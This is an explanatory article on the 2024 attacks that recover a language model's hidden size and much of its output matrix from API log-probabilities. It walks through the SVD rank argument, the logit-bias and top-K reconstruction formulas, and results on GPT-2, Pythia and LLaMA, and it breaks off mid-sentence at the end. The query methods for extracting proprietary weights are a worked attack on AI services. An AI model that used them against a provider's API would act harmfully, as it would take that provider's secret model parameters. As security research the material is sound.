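# Recovering a language model's output layer from the probabilities its API returns

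## How a language model's output layer works and what an API reveals

A large language model writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step, the network condenses the text so far into a list of a few thousand numbers. Its last layer, a single matrix, turns that list into a score for every token in the vocabulary. Companies that sell access to such models usually keep the matrix and the other weights secret, and often the size of the network too. Customers send text to an API (an interface that programs call over the internet) and get text back, sometimes with a few token probabilities.

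In March 2024 two groups independently published a way to recover the size of the secret matrix, and most of its contents, from those probabilities. Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024), in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, tried it on OpenAI's commercial models with the company's permission. Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2024), in *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information*, used nearly the same method but focused more on what outsiders could check with it. The attack uses elementary linear algebra and works because the matrix is much taller than it is wide.

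### From a prompt to a probability

Software first splits a prompt, such as "The capital of France is", into tokens from a fixed vocabulary of v entries. A transformer, the kind of network behind nearly all current language models, then passes the tokens through a stack of layers and ends with a vector x of h numbers, called the final hidden vector. The length h is the hidden size (some papers say embedding size, or width).

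Most models normalise this vector just before the output layer. LayerNorm subtracts the average of the vector's h entries from each entry, rescales the result to a standard size, and applies a learned scale and usually a learned offset to each entry. RMSNorm skips the subtraction and only rescales.

The model then multiplies x by the output matrix W, which has v rows, one for each token, and h columns. The result, z = Wx, contains a raw score for each token, called a logit, which is the sum of the products of that token's row entries with the entries of x. For LLaMA, Meta's family of open models, Carlini and colleagues give v as 32,000 and h as 4,096 to 8,192, depending on the model. In the smallest LLaMA, W has 131 million entries, or about 2% of the model's parameters. They put GPT-4's vocabulary at about 100,000 tokens.

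Logits can be any real numbers, so a last function, the softmax, converts them into probabilities that sum to one:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

APIs tend to report the logarithm of this, the log-probability or logprob:

log pᵢ = zᵢ − log Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

The second term is the same for every token, so a logprob is a logit minus a shared constant. The probabilities determine the logits except for this constant. Adding a number c to every logit turns each exp(zᵢ) into exp(c)·exp(zᵢ), and the factor exp(c) cancels because it appears in the numerator and in every term of the denominator. For example, logits of 2, 1 and 0 give probabilities of 66.5%, 24.5% and 9.0%, and so do logits of 7, 6 and 5.

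An attacker loses little by seeing logprobs instead of logits, because the differences between tokens are the same: log pᵢ − log pⱼ = zᵢ − zⱼ. Anyone who has the logprobs of all v tokens can subtract their mean to get the logits minus the logits' mean. Both 2024 papers use this method.

### Why the scores fill so little of the space

Finlayson and colleagues illustrate the central fact with a toy model that has three tokens and a hidden size of one. Suppose its output matrix is the single column (3, 1, −1). However elaborate the network underneath, all it can pass to the last layer is one number, and these are the outputs for three different prompts:

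| Hidden number | Logits | Logprobs | Logprobs minus their average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3, 1, −1 | −0.14, −2.14, −4.14 | 2, 0, −2 |
| 2 | 6, 2, −2 | −0.02, −4.02, −8.02 | 4, 0, −4 |
| −1 | −3, −1, 1 | −4.14, −2.14, −0.14 | −2, 0, 2 |

Every logit vector is a multiple of (3, 1, −1). Plotted in three dimensions, they all fall on one line through the origin. The raw logprobs do not, because the softmax has shifted each of them by a different amount, but subtracting the average puts them back on a line, this time the multiples of (2, 0, −2). Somebody who saw only the last column could conclude that the hidden size is one. They could not tell how long the column of W is, since a W twice as large with hidden numbers half as large would produce identical outputs. (With a larger hidden size the same ambiguity becomes an unknown h-by-h matrix.)

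A subspace is a line, a plane or a higher-dimensional equivalent that passes through the origin. The rank of a matrix is the number of independent directions among its columns, which is also the dimension of the subspace they span. Wx is a weighted sum of W's h columns, so every logit vector the model can produce lies in a subspace of at most h dimensions. This is the output subspace, which Finlayson and colleagues call the model's image. In the smallest LLaMA, it has 4,096 dimensions within a 32,000-dimensional space.

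The singular value decomposition (SVD) gives the rank of a matrix. It factors the matrix into perpendicular directions, each with a strength called a singular value, and the rank is the number of nonzero singular values. For the 3-by-3 matrix whose columns are the three logit vectors from the table, the SVD gives one singular value of about 8.1 and two zeros. On a real model, rounding errors turn the zeros into small positive numbers, so one counts only the values clearly above the noise, and this count is called the numerical rank. Seeing where the values drop off requires more than h outputs, because a matrix with n columns can't have a rank above n.

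Long before anyone thought of the low rank as a leak, Yang, Dai and colleagues (2017) worried in *Breaking the Softmax Bottleneck* that it made language models worse. They considered a table of the true log-probabilities, with a row for every context and a column for every token. A model with hidden size h can only produce tables of rank up to h, or h + 1 with the softmax's shift. If the true table has a higher rank, the model must get some contexts wrong, however good the rest of the network is. They suspected that the true rank was very high. They could not prove it without access to the true distribution, but hidden sizes at the time were only a few hundred, while vocabularies had up to 100,000 tokens. They averaged several softmaxes to break the linear structure, which cut perplexity (a measure of prediction error) on the Penn Treebank benchmark from 51.1 to 47.7. Most later models still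 used a single softmax, so the limit on rank still applied to them.

### What an API lets a user see

If APIs returned all v logits, the attack would amount to running an SVD. Carlini and colleagues knew of no production API that did. Finlayson and colleagues suppose that providers withhold the full set mainly because 100,000 numbers per token is a lot to send, and possibly also to protect their models from being copied. The attack therefore depends on how much a user can reconstruct from the settings an API offers. The settings below are those that APIs offered up to early 2024, before providers reacted.

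The most useful of these was top-K logprobs, which returned the log-probabilities of the K most likely tokens alongside each generated token. The two papers used K = 5. With this feature alone, an attacker who repeats a prompt sees the same five tokens every time and learns nothing about the other 99,995 in a 100,000-token vocabulary.

Logit bias lets the user add a number B to the logits of chosen tokens before the softmax. It is intended for uses such as banning a word or forcing an answer into a fixed format. OpenAI's version accepted biases from −100 to 100 on up to 300 tokens per request. A bias as large as 100 can push practically any token into the top five, so that the API returns its logprob.

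The API divides the logits by a number called the temperature before it samples a token. Low temperatures favour the most likely tokens, and at temperature zero the API returns the token with the highest logit. Even without logprobs, an attacker then learns that the returned token's logit plus its bias was at least as high as every other token's logit plus bias.

The fourth setting, echo, made the API repeat the prompt in its answer. Combined with logprobs, it returned log probabilities at every position in the prompt, so one long request could replace many short ones. OpenAI stopped allowing the two settings together in 2023.

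The output-layer attack needs only an ordinary customer account, since in both papers the attacker can only choose prompts and settings and look at the answers. Carlini and colleagues explicitly assume that the attacker starts with no knowledge of the weights and can't learn anything from how long the server takes or from any other detail of the implementation. Other work assumes more access. Earlier research had shown that an attacker on the same server as a model could recover the size of every hidden layer, and *ML Models Are Not Ciphers* (2026) examines how much an attacker can learn by measuring a chip's power consumption.

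### Earlier ways of stealing a model

The field goes back to Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues' *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs* (2016). Their simplest target was logistic regression, which computes a weighted sum of d input features plus an offset and converts the result into a probability. Reversing that conversion turns each answer into a linear equation in the d + 1 unknown weights and offset, so d + 1 random queries are usually enough to solve for them. They trained target models in their own Amazon accounts and copied one exactly with 650 queries in 70 seconds. When they assumed an API that returned only the predicted label, their attacks still worked but needed up to 100 times as many queries.

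Copying a logistic regression model's behaviour amounts to copying its parameters, but this is not true of neural networks. Krishna, Tomar and colleagues (2019), in *Thieves on Sesame Street!*, copied the behaviour of systems built on the language model BERT by sending queries and training a new model on the answers. Even random strings of words worked as queries. Such a copy may perform well even though its weights are very different from the original's. Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues (2019), in *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks*, drew distinctions between attackers' goals that the field still uses: a model that is good at the same task, one that agrees with the original, including its mistakes, or one that matches it on every possible input. They also pointed out that recovering identical weights is impossible for many networks. In a common kind of network,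 for example, doubling the weights going into a neuron and halving the ones coming out has no observable effect.

That common kind uses ReLU, the function max(0, x), and attacks that recover parameters were first developed for networks that use it. A ReLU network is piecewise linear, so as the input moves along a line, the output changes at a constant rate until a neuron switches on or off and the slope jumps. The size of the jump in different input directions reveals that neuron's weights. Jagielski and colleagues extracted two-layer networks this way. *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Isolated Bias-Free GLU Feed-Forward Blocks by Antipodal Separation* (Shi and Fu, 2026) reviews later work, which extracted deeper networks and reached 1.2 million parameters.

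The attacks on ReLU networks do not transfer to commercial language models. They require changing the input by tiny amounts, but an API accepts only whole tokens. They also look for kinks in the activation functions, and Hasan and Vassilev (2026) explain in *Curvature Cryptanalysis of Smooth Transformer Feed-Forward Networks* that transformers mostly use smooth functions, which have none. Carlini and colleagues add that transformers contain components the ReLU attacks cannot handle, that they are orders of magnitude larger, and that their APIs return numbers of limited precision. *ML Models Are Not Ciphers* still describes the ReLU attacks as dependent on small models and, typically, 64-bit arithmetic.

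Hasan and Vassilev used the curvature of smooth functions, instead of kinks, to recover the approximate directions of the hidden weights in small image transformers. Shi and Fu reproduced isolated blocks from Qwen and Gemma language models to within 1% median error in high-precision arithmetic. But both teams fed chosen vectors directly into one block and read its raw output. Shi and Fu write that getting those readings from a model's final answers "remains unsolved".

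The last layer is a much easier target. It is linear, only the softmax stands between it and the user, and the attacker doesn't need to control the hidden vectors as long as different prompts produce different enough ones. *Grey-box Extraction of Natural Language Models* (Zanella-Béguelin, Tople and colleagues, 2021) had already exploited this in an easier setting, where the victim model is a public encoder such as BERT, left unchanged, with a private classification layer trained on top. The attacker can run the encoder too, and therefore knows the hidden vector behind every answer. Subtracting the first class's logprob from the others removes the softmax's constant and leaves a system of linear equations for the private layer. For BERT, which has a hidden size of 768, an attack with 1,536 queries gave a copy that agreed with the victim on every test input. If the encoder had also been adjusted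 in training, the attacker's hidden vectors were only approximate and agreement fell, to 82% in the better cases.

The 2024 attackers had no public encoder to run, so they did not know the hidden vectors, but they could use the language model's much larger output. A sentiment classifier with two classes and a hidden size of 768 produces logits that fill their whole two-dimensional space, so they don't reveal the hidden size. In a language model with 32,000 tokens and a hidden size of 4,096, the logits occupy a subspace of at most 4,096 dimensions, and the SVD detects how many dimensions it has. According to the group's blog post, which has the same title as the paper, *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024), Carlini's group had the idea in 2020 but saw no interesting use for it until October 2023, when it noticed that the APIs behind products like ChatGPT returned enough information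 to make it work.

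## Open models with all logits visible: recovering the hidden size and the output matrix

In this setting, an attacker can send any prompt and read the logits of all v tokens. Commercial APIs do not offer this, but anyone can simulate it by running an open model and looking only at its output. Because the model's weights are public, they can then test the attack by comparing the recovered hidden size and output matrix with the real ones. An attacker who has reconstructed the logits from a commercial API can use the same method.

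### The rank of a stack of answers

The attacker sends n different prompts and places the n logit vectors side by side as the columns of a matrix Q, which has v rows and n columns. Each column is W times the hidden vector for that prompt. If H is the h-by-n matrix whose columns are those hidden vectors, then

Q = WH

The attacker sees only Q. Its columns are logit vectors, so they all lie in the output subspace, which has at most h dimensions. Q therefore has rank at most h, as Carlini and colleagues and Finlayson and colleagues each prove.

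Q has rank h if W and H both have rank h. The hidden vectors in H then span the whole h-dimensional hidden space, so the columns of Q span the column space of W, which has dimension h. H can have rank h only if there are at least h prompts. With enough prompts, the condition fails only if all the hidden vectors lie in a lower-dimensional subspace or if one column of W is a weighted sum of the others. Carlini and colleagues consider both very unlikely.

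The prompts can be meaningless. Carlini and colleagues sent random text, and Finlayson and colleagues sent single-token prompts, each a different token.

### Telling real singular values from rounding errors

Commercial models may store numbers in only 16 or 8 bits, so the attacker has to use the numerical rank of Q. To find it, Carlini and colleagues sort the singular values from largest to smallest, σ₁ ≥ σ₂ ≥ …, and calculate the ratio of each to the next, σᵢ/σᵢ₊₁. They estimate h as the position i with the largest ratio.

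Suppose the singular values are 900, 40, 12, 0.0003 and 0.0002. The ratios between consecutive values are 22.5, 3.3, 40,000 and 1.5. The largest ratio comes after the third value, so the estimate is 3. Using differences instead of ratios would give 1, because the largest difference is between 900 and 40. Real output matrices can also have a large gap after the first value. Cancedda (2024), in *Spectral Filters, Dark Signals, and Attention Sinks*, found that the output matrix of LLaMA-2 13B has one very large singular value, whose direction mostly reflects how common each token is, followed by thousands of smaller ones that decline only at the very end.

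*Can Watermarking Techniques Help Prevent LLM Model Stealing?* (Boyle, Hajiaghayi and colleagues, 2026) applies a theorem that Hermann Weyl proved in 1912 to this attack. If rounding changes Q into Q + E, no singular value moves by more than the largest singular value of E. The values that should be zero therefore stay within that limit, and the drop is visible as long as the smallest of the other values is well above it. So the method has trouble with models in which some directions have very small singular values, rather than with large models as such.

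The drop in the singular values appears only when the number of prompts exceeds the hidden size h. Each prompt beyond h adds a singular value about as small as the rounding errors. Carlini and colleagues demonstrated this on Pythia-1.4B, an open research model with a hidden size of 2,048. The number of significant singular values grew with every query up to 2,048, then stopped. In principle, h + 1 prompts are enough, but Finlayson and colleagues suggest about 1,000 more than h, or roughly 5,100 prompts for a hidden size of 4,096.

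### Fewer tokens, and logprobs instead of logits

The attacker can find h from the logits of only some of the tokens. These logits form a subset of the rows of Q, which equals the corresponding rows of W multiplied by H. Its rank is still h unless the chosen rows of W have a lower rank. The number of tokens, like the number of prompts, must be larger than h, or there would be no drop in the singular values.

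This reduces the number of logits an attacker needs. For LLaMA-7B, with v = 32,000 and h = 4,096, an attacker could use 5,000 prompts and 5,000 tokens, or 25 million logits, instead of the 160 million in 5,000 complete outputs. The saving is larger for models with larger vocabularies and matters most when each logit costs money. Recovering all of W still requires logits for every token, because the row of W for any token missing from Q remains unknown.

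An attacker with logprobs has to centre them first, by subtracting from each column of Q its own average. Otherwise the softmax's shifts add a new direction to Q, the one in which all tokens rise or fall together, and the attacker would usually count h + 1 dimensions. Finlayson and colleagues use the statisticians' name for centring, the centred log-ratio transform:

clr(p)ᵢ = log pᵢ − (1/v) Σⱼ log pⱼ

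The rank argument still holds after centring because centring is linear. It multiplies Q by a fixed v-by-v matrix P, which subtracts each column's average from the entries in that column. The centred answers are PQ = (PW)H, so the lemma applies with PW in place of W. PW also has rank h, unless some hidden vector raises the logits of all tokens by the same amount, in which case the count is one too low. If the attacker has logits for only some of the tokens, they subtract the average over those tokens instead.

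The attacker gets a version of W with the average row subtracted from every row. No method can recover the average row from probabilities alone, because adding the same vector to every row of W shifts all the logits for a given prompt equally, which leaves the probabilities unchanged.

### From the subspace to the matrix

The SVD that gives h also gives the matrix. It factors Q into three parts,

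Q = UΣVᵀ

Once the attacker has discarded the singular values that come from rounding, U has v rows and h columns, Σ is an h-by-h diagonal matrix of singular values, and V has n rows and h columns. (V has nothing to do with the vocabulary size v.) The columns of V are perpendicular and have length one, so VᵀV is the identity matrix. Multiplying both sides by V therefore gives QV = UΣ. Since Q = WH,

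UΣ = W(HV) = WG

where G = HV is an h-by-h matrix. The attacker has calculated UΣ and so possesses WG. G must be invertible, because WG has rank h and would have a lower rank if G did. But G depends on the hidden vectors, which the attacker has never seen. This is recovery up to an invertible matrix.

In this example, two models each have four tokens (v = 4) and a hidden size of two. The first model's output matrix has the rows (1, 0), (0, 1), (0, −1) and (−1, 0), and three prompts produce the hidden vectors (4, 0), (5, 3) and (2, 6). The second model has a different output matrix, and the same prompts produce the hidden vectors (4, 0), (2, 3) and (−4, 6).

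| Token | Row of the first W | Row of the second W | Logits for the three prompts (both models) | Row of UΣ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 0 | 1, 1 | 4, 5, 2 | 6, 3 |
| B | 0, 1 | 0, 1 | 0, 3, 6 | 6, −3 |
| C | 0, −1 | 0, −1 | 0, −3, −6 | −6, 3 |
| D | −1, 0 | −1, −1 | −4, −5, −2 | −6, −3 |

The two models give identical logits. For token A and the second prompt, for example, the first model calculates 1×5 + 0×3 = 5 and the second 1×2 + 1×3 = 5. The singular values of the table of logits are 12, 6 and 0, so the attacker correctly concludes that h = 2. The last column shows the matrix the attacker recovers, though an SVD program might reverse the signs in either of that matrix's two columns. G has the rows (6, 3) and (6, −3) for the first model, and (0, 6) and (6, −3) for the second. The attacker can't determine from the logits which G is right.

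Carlini and colleagues prove that the same trick works on a whole transformer without normalisation layers. The final hidden vector in a transformer is a sum of contributions from its layers. For any invertible h-by-h matrix S, we can replace W by WS, multiply the weights that produce each layer's contribution by S⁻¹, and multiply the weights that each layer applies to the running sum by S. Every hidden vector x becomes S⁻¹x, and the logits are still WS·S⁻¹x = Wx, so no number of queries can distinguish the two networks. Normalisation layers rule out most choices of S, because they rescale each vector to a standard length and most choices of S would change the result. Rotations remain possible because they preserve lengths, so no attacker can recover W exactly, although an attacker can narrow G down to a rotation in small models.

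The columns of WG span the same space as those of W, so the attacker still knows the output subspace exactly, apart from rounding. In the example, this subspace consists of all logit vectors of the form (a, b, −b, −a). The attacker knows that C's logit is always the negative of B's, and can work out all four logits for a new prompt from those of A and B. Any linear relation between the rows of W also holds in WG. For example, if one token's row in W is the sum of two others, the same is true in WG.

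The recovered matrix does not preserve the lengths of W's rows or the angles between them. The rows for A and B are at right angles in the first W, 45 degrees apart in the second, and about 53 degrees apart in UΣ. A's row has length 1 in the first model, 1.4 in the second and 6.7 in UΣ. Researchers often use the angle between two tokens' rows to measure how similarly a model treats the tokens, but they can't get that angle from WG. For LLaMA-7B, G contains 16.8 million unknown numbers, compared with 131 million in W, so the logits determine about 87% of the matrix's degrees of freedom.

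The output subspace also restricts the order in which a model can rank its tokens. In the example, only 8 of the 24 possible orders of A, B, C and D can occur (ignoring ties), and in a real vocabulary the share is extremely small. In *Token Rankings are Unforgeable Language Model Signatures*, Finlayson, Grivas and colleagues (2026) used this restriction to recover the output layers of open models to within a small margin from complete rankings of the vocabulary, without any probabilities.

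### Tests on GPT-2, Pythia and LLaMA

Carlini and colleagues tried both steps on six open models. To measure the error in the recovered matrix, they had to remove G, so they used the true W to find the h-by-h matrix that brought UΣ closest to W. This meant solving a least-squares problem with v equations and h unknowns for each of W's h columns. They then took the root-mean-square difference between the entries of the aligned matrix and W. An attacker could not do this alignment without already having W.

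| Model | True hidden size | Recovered hidden size | Error in W after alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 768 | 757 ± 1 | 4·10⁻⁴ |
| GPT-2 XL | 1,600 | 1,599 ± 1 | 6·10⁻⁴ |
| Pythia-1.4B | 2,048 | 2,047 ± 1 | 3·10⁻⁵ |
| Pythia-6.9B | 4,096 | 4,096 ± 1 | 4·10⁻⁵ |
| LLaMA-7B | 4,096 | 4,096 ± 2 | 8·10⁻⁵ |
| LLaMA-65B | 8,192 | 8,192 ± 2 | 5·10⁻⁵ |

For comparison, the paper gives the error of a randomly initialised model as 2·10⁻², which it describes as over 100 to 500 times the error of the attack. That is about right for Pythia and LLaMA, where the ratio runs from 250 to about 670, but for the two GPT-2 models it is only 50 and 33. Even so, these are close matches, and the alignment alone can't have produced them. A random matrix of LLaMA-7B's shape, aligned with W in the same way, would still be off by about 93% of the typical size of W's entries, because 4,096 random directions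 cover only about an eighth of a 32,000-dimensional space.

Other groups found the same drop in the singular values. Finlayson and colleagues tested Pythia models with hidden sizes from 512 to 1,024, and the drop came exactly at the hidden size each time. Boyle and colleagues sent Mistral-7B 10,000 prompts of two random tokens each and saw a clear drop at 4,096, the model's hidden size.

### Why GPT-2 Small seems to have 757 dimensions

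The only clear error in the table is for GPT-2 Small, where the estimate was 11 too low. Because the model is open, Carlini and colleagues could collect its hidden vectors directly, which they did for 10,000 queries. They applied the SVD and found that, at the model's default precision, the vectors spanned only 757 dimensions. The attack had correctly measured the rank of H, which in this case was lower than h.

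When they ran the model with 64-bit numbers, all 768 directions appeared, but the last dozen or so singular values were much smaller than the rest. At normal precision, these had been too small to distinguish from rounding errors, as expected from Weyl's theorem. The attack therefore counts the dimensions that visibly affect the output, which can be slightly fewer than the number in the model's specification.

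A direction that barely affects the output can still matter inside the network. Cancedda studied the 5% of directions to which LLaMA-2's output matrix responds most weakly. Removing them from the early layers' results made the model's predictions much worse. These directions mainly hold a large vector at the first token. This vector lets attention heads, which draw information from earlier tokens, attend harmlessly to the first token when they have nothing to contribute. The last few layers erase the vector before it reaches the output.

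### Detecting the type of normalisation

The estimates for GPT-2 XL and Pythia-1.4B are one too low, within the stated margin. In their blog post, Carlini and colleagues attribute the Pythia result to the type of normalisation. LayerNorm subtracts the average, which confines the hidden vector to h − 1 dimensions. But according to the paper, the models it surveyed all use the learned offset, which restores the missing dimension. The two explanations are compatible if the offset has only a small component outside the smaller subspace. The last singular value would then be real but small, and the largest ratio could come one place early.

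The offset also makes it possible to tell LayerNorm from RMSNorm, which doesn't subtract the average. The offset is the same for every prompt, so it disappears when the attacker subtracts one prompt's logits from another's:

z₁ − z₀ = W(x₁ − x₀)

If the model uses LayerNorm, the differences x₁ − x₀ lie in h − 1 dimensions, so the measured rank is one less than h. If it uses RMSNorm, the rank stays at h. To make the test work on models with less than 32-bit precision, Carlini and colleagues subtracted the average over all prompts instead of a single prompt's logits. This average is taken for each token across prompts, whereas the one used to centre logprobs is taken for each prompt across tokens. Calculating the average over prompts at low precision before switching to 64-bit numbers for the SVD also helped.

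The last singular value dropped for GPT-2 and Pythia, which use LayerNorm, but not for LLaMA, which uses RMSNorm. It also dropped for ada and babbage, two of OpenAI's GPT-3 models, as expected, since their architecture is taken almost entirely from GPT-2. None of the open models with RMSNorm had learned offsets, so offsets rather than LayerNorm might have caused the drop. Carlini and colleagues checked this on Gopher-7B, a DeepMind model with unpublished weights that has both RMSNorm and offsets, and its last singular value did not drop.

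### Storing the weights in 8 or 4 bits

Companies often quantise their models, storing each weight in fewer bits to save memory and time. Carlini and colleagues found that this rounding did not hide the drop in singular values in Llama-7B. They compared the usual 16-bit model with 8-bit and 4-bit versions, using 1,024, 2,048, 4,096 and 8,192 queries, and saw no meaningful difference. The attack recovered the same hidden size from the same number of queries.

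They suggest that quantisation adds too little noise to matter, since it hardly affects a model's performance. The rank lemma gives a stronger reason. Rounding the entries of W changes the matrix slightly but leaves it with only h columns, and rounding the weights in earlier layers changes only the hidden vectors. The logits therefore stay in an h-dimensional subspace however coarse the weights are, apart from rounding in the calculation itself. Noise that a provider deliberately adds to the logits can push them out of the subspace, because it enters after the multiplication by W.

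## APIs that return a few log-probabilities and accept a logit bias

An attacker using the rank argument on a commercial model needs full outputs, but the API returns only K logprobs at a time. Until early 2024, an attacker could rebuild the rest by combining top-K logprobs with logit bias. OpenAI's *Using logprobs* (2023), a guide for developers, gave the largest permitted K as 5. The maximum logit bias of 100 was far stronger than ordinary uses required. In an example about a recipe website on OpenAI's help page for the setting, a bias of 1 on "microwave" often failed to bring the word into the text, 5 worked well, and 10 brought it in too often.

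Because the API applied the bias before calculating the logprobs and selecting the K largest, a user could choose which tokens it returned.

If APIs returned logits, the attacker could add a large bias B to K tokens, read their logits, subtract B and repeat with the next K tokens, recovering all v logits in v/K queries. But APIs return logprobs, and each logprob is the logit minus a constant that depends on all the logits, including the biased ones. That constant changes with every query, so subtracting B is not enough.

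### Comparing each token with the likeliest one

The unknown constant is the same for every token within a single answer, so the attacker can cancel it by making one reference token appear in every answer. The natural choice is R, the token with the highest unbiased probability, because it needs no bias to stay near the top. The attacker finds R with one unbiased query and then adds B to K − 1 other tokens at a time.

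Let c be the constant for one such query. The API returns these logprobs for R and for a biased token i:

y_R = z_R − c

yᵢ = zᵢ + B − c

Subtracting the second line from the first removes c, and moving B to the other side gives

z_R − zᵢ = y_R − yᵢ + B

Each query reveals K − 1 logits relative to R's. After about v/(K − 1) queries, the attacker knows every logit up to a shared additive constant. They can then set z_R to zero and centre the result as before. R can differ between prompts because centring removes its logit from each column of Q separately.

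In an example with K = 3 and a vocabulary of five tokens, the prompt is "The capital of France is", and the attacker adds a bias of 10 to "located" and "banana".

| Token | Logit (hidden from the attacker) | Logprob without bias | Logit after the bias | Logprob after the bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris | 6 | −0.185 | 6 | −6.010 |
| the | 4 | −2.185 | 4 | not returned |
| a | 3 | −3.185 | 3 | not returned |
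| located | 2 | not returned | 12 | −0.010 |
| banana | −3 | not returned | 7 | −5.010 |

The unbiased query returns the three most likely tokens, so the attacker already knows that "the" is 2 below "Paris" and "a" is 3 below. For "located", the biased query gives a gap below "Paris" of −6.010 + 0.010 + 10 = 4, which matches the difference between the true logits, 6 and 2. For "banana", it gives −6.010 + 5.010 + 10 = 9, which is also correct. Subtracting 10 from the logprob of "located" would give −10.010, but its true logprob is −4.185.

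Carlini and colleagues print the relation with a minus sign in front of B. This must be a slip, because it would put "located" 16 above "Paris", the likeliest token. Finlayson and colleagues have the sign right. They write the same relation in terms of the original probabilities pᵢ and p_R and the reported ones, p′ᵢ and p′_R:

log pᵢ = log p′ᵢ − B − log p′_R + log p_R

For "located" this comes to −0.010 − 10 + 6.010 − 0.185 = −4.185, the true logprob.

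The bias must lift each chosen token above every unbiased token except R. Finlayson and colleagues assume that no two logits differ by more than the largest bias the API allows. This assumption is mild when the limit is 100, and the attacker can check it because the API's response shows which tokens it contains. The attacker biases only four tokens per request, which is within OpenAI's limit of 300.

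The idea predates the attack on the output layer. In *Language Model Inversion*, Morris, Zhao and colleagues (2023) wanted full outputs to guess prompts hidden from the user. One version of their method works with APIs that return the top two logprobs. With K = 2, each query yields one logit, so a full output takes v queries. A slower version searches for the right bias without using any logprobs.

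### Getting K logits from K logprobs

The reference token takes up one of the K places in every API response. Both 2024 papers describe a way to free that place for another token by calculating the softmax's normalizing constant from the size of the bias.

Suppose the attacker biases K tokens and all of them come back. Let P be their total probability before the bias and P′ their total in the answer. The bias multiplies exp(z) by e^B for these tokens and leaves it alone for all others. So it multiplies the odds of getting one of the K tokens, rather than any other token, by e^B:

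P′/(1 − P′) = e^B · P/(1 − P)

The attacker can read P′ from the answer and chose B, so P is the only unknown. The bias also leaves the proportions among the K tokens unchanged, because it multiplies all of them by the same factor. This means that pᵢ/P = p′ᵢ/P′, and combining the two equations gives

pᵢ = p′ᵢ / (e^B(1 − P′) + P′)

A full output now takes v/K queries. In *Obtaining logprobs from an LLM API*, Finlayson derives the formula for one token from its odds, then extends it to K tokens. Carlini and colleagues reach the same result by solving K linear equations in the K unknown values of exp(zᵢ).

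The formula is exact, but it works badly on rounded numbers because of the term 1 − P′. The bias has to be large enough to put all K tokens at the top, which usually gives them nearly all the probability and makes P′ close to 1. Subtracting P′ from 1 then cancels the reliable digits and leaves mostly rounding error, a problem called catastrophic cancellation. The formula then multiplies the result by e^B.

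Suppose in the example the attacker adds 10 to "a", "located" and "banana", and the API rounds logprobs to three decimals. The true P′ is 0.99925, so 1 − P′ is 0.00075. The rounded logprobs are each off by less than 0.0002, but the attacker who uses them calculates 1 − P′ as 0.00093. The attacker then concludes that "a" had a probability of 3.4% instead of 4.1%, an error of about 0.2 in the logit. With the same rounding, the reference-token method would be off by at most 0.001, since it only adds and subtracts logprobs. Raising the bias from 10 to 20 would make 1 − P′ about 22,000 times smaller.

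Real APIs return more digits than this, but not always enough. In one sample output in OpenAI's guide, the top token has a logprob of exactly 0.0, even though the second token has a logprob of −18.75, or a probability of about 7 in a billion. If an attacker with K = 1 read 0.0 for a biased token, the formula would give that token an original probability of 1, whatever the true value was.

A smaller bias avoids the cancellation but may not bring the tokens into the answer. Carlini and colleagues describe two ways to handle this that other researchers had published in the meantime. Chiu's program openlogprobs starts with a low bias on the whole vocabulary, then raises it for the tokens that have not yet appeared. Hayase and colleagues biased one token at a time and set B to minus a rough estimate they already had of its logprob. This raises the token's probability to about one half, where 1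 − P′ is no longer small.

Finlayson gives another variant for users who want only the likeliest tokens. Instead of raising unknown tokens, it lowers those already known, so that the next K come to the top. If the known tokens have a total original probability of S and each gets a bias of −b, then a newly visible token's original probability is

pᵢ = p′ᵢ · (1 + (e^(−b) − 1)S)

This is convenient for the first few dozen tokens, which often have most of the probability. It would not have produced a full output from OpenAI's API, because the limit of 300 biased tokens would have stopped it at about 305.

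Carlini and colleagues also cover attackers who cannot fully control the biases or which tokens the API returns. Each returned logprob gives one linear equation in the unknown values of exp(zⱼ), whatever the biases were. With one logit fixed at zero, v − 1 suitable equations determine the other logits. If the attacker has more equations, fitting them all by least squares improves the precision.

### Using only the top logprob and a bias of −1

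Carlini and colleagues then asked how far a provider could restrict the API and still leave it open to attack. They assumed it returned only the logprob of the most likely token and allowed each bias to be only 0 or −1. They thought this was stricter than any API a provider would offer. An attacker can't push an unlikely token to the top with a bias of −1, so the API never returns that token's logprob.

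But lowering one token slightly raises the probability of all the others, including the top one. The size of that rise depends on how much probability the lowered token had. Let N be the sum of exp(zⱼ) over the vocabulary and p the probability of the token t that the attacker wants to measure. A bias of −1 on t multiplies its share of the sum, pN, by 1/e, so the sum becomes N(1 + (1/e − 1)p). The top token's own logit stays the same. If y is its logprob without the bias and y′ its logprob with it, then

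y − y′ = log(1 + (1/e − 1)p)

and therefore

p = (exp(y − y′) − 1) / (1/e − 1)

The formula gives a probability, although the paper's main text calls it a logprob. The attacker has to take its logarithm before using it with the other logprobs.

In the example, a bias of −1 on "located" raises the logprob of "Paris" from −0.1853 to −0.1756. Applying the formula to this difference gives "located" a probability of 1.5%, which matches its true logprob of −4.185. The method needs one unbiased query per prompt, plus one biased query for each token.

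The method is weakest for unlikely tokens, which make up most of a real vocabulary. Lowering the logit of "banana", which has a probability of about 1 in 10,000, changes the logprob of "Paris" by 0.00006. For a token with a probability of one in a billion, the change would be about 6·10⁻¹⁰. A 32-bit number near −0.185 can only change in steps of about 1.5·10⁻⁸, so the attacker would see no change.

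### Collecting several outputs from one request

Carlini and colleagues count both the tokens and the queries an attack uses. Most APIs charge by the token, so the number of tokens sent and received determines the price. Most also limit how many queries a customer may make in a given time, so the number of queries determines how long the attack takes.

The basic reference-token method with K = 5 needs a quarter of a query for each logit. A query contains at least one prompt token and one generated token, so the minimum is half a token per logit. Some models also add a fixed number of billed tokens to every request. Carlini and colleagues counted seven for GPT-3.5 Turbo, which raises the minimum to nine tokens per query, or 2.25 per logit.

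A longer answer spreads that overhead over more logits, because the API returns top-K logprobs at every position it generates. But the attacker has to know in advance what the model will write, because rebuilding one full output takes thousands of requests with different biased tokens, and the text before each position must be the same in all of them.

Carlini and colleagues solve this by forcing the model to repeat itself. They choose a token x and give it a large bias B, and they give four other tokens a smaller bias B′. B′ has to be large enough to bring these four into the top five, but small enough that x always comes first. The model then writes x over and over, and the API returns the logprobs of x and the other four tokens at each position. With x as the reference token, the relation becomes

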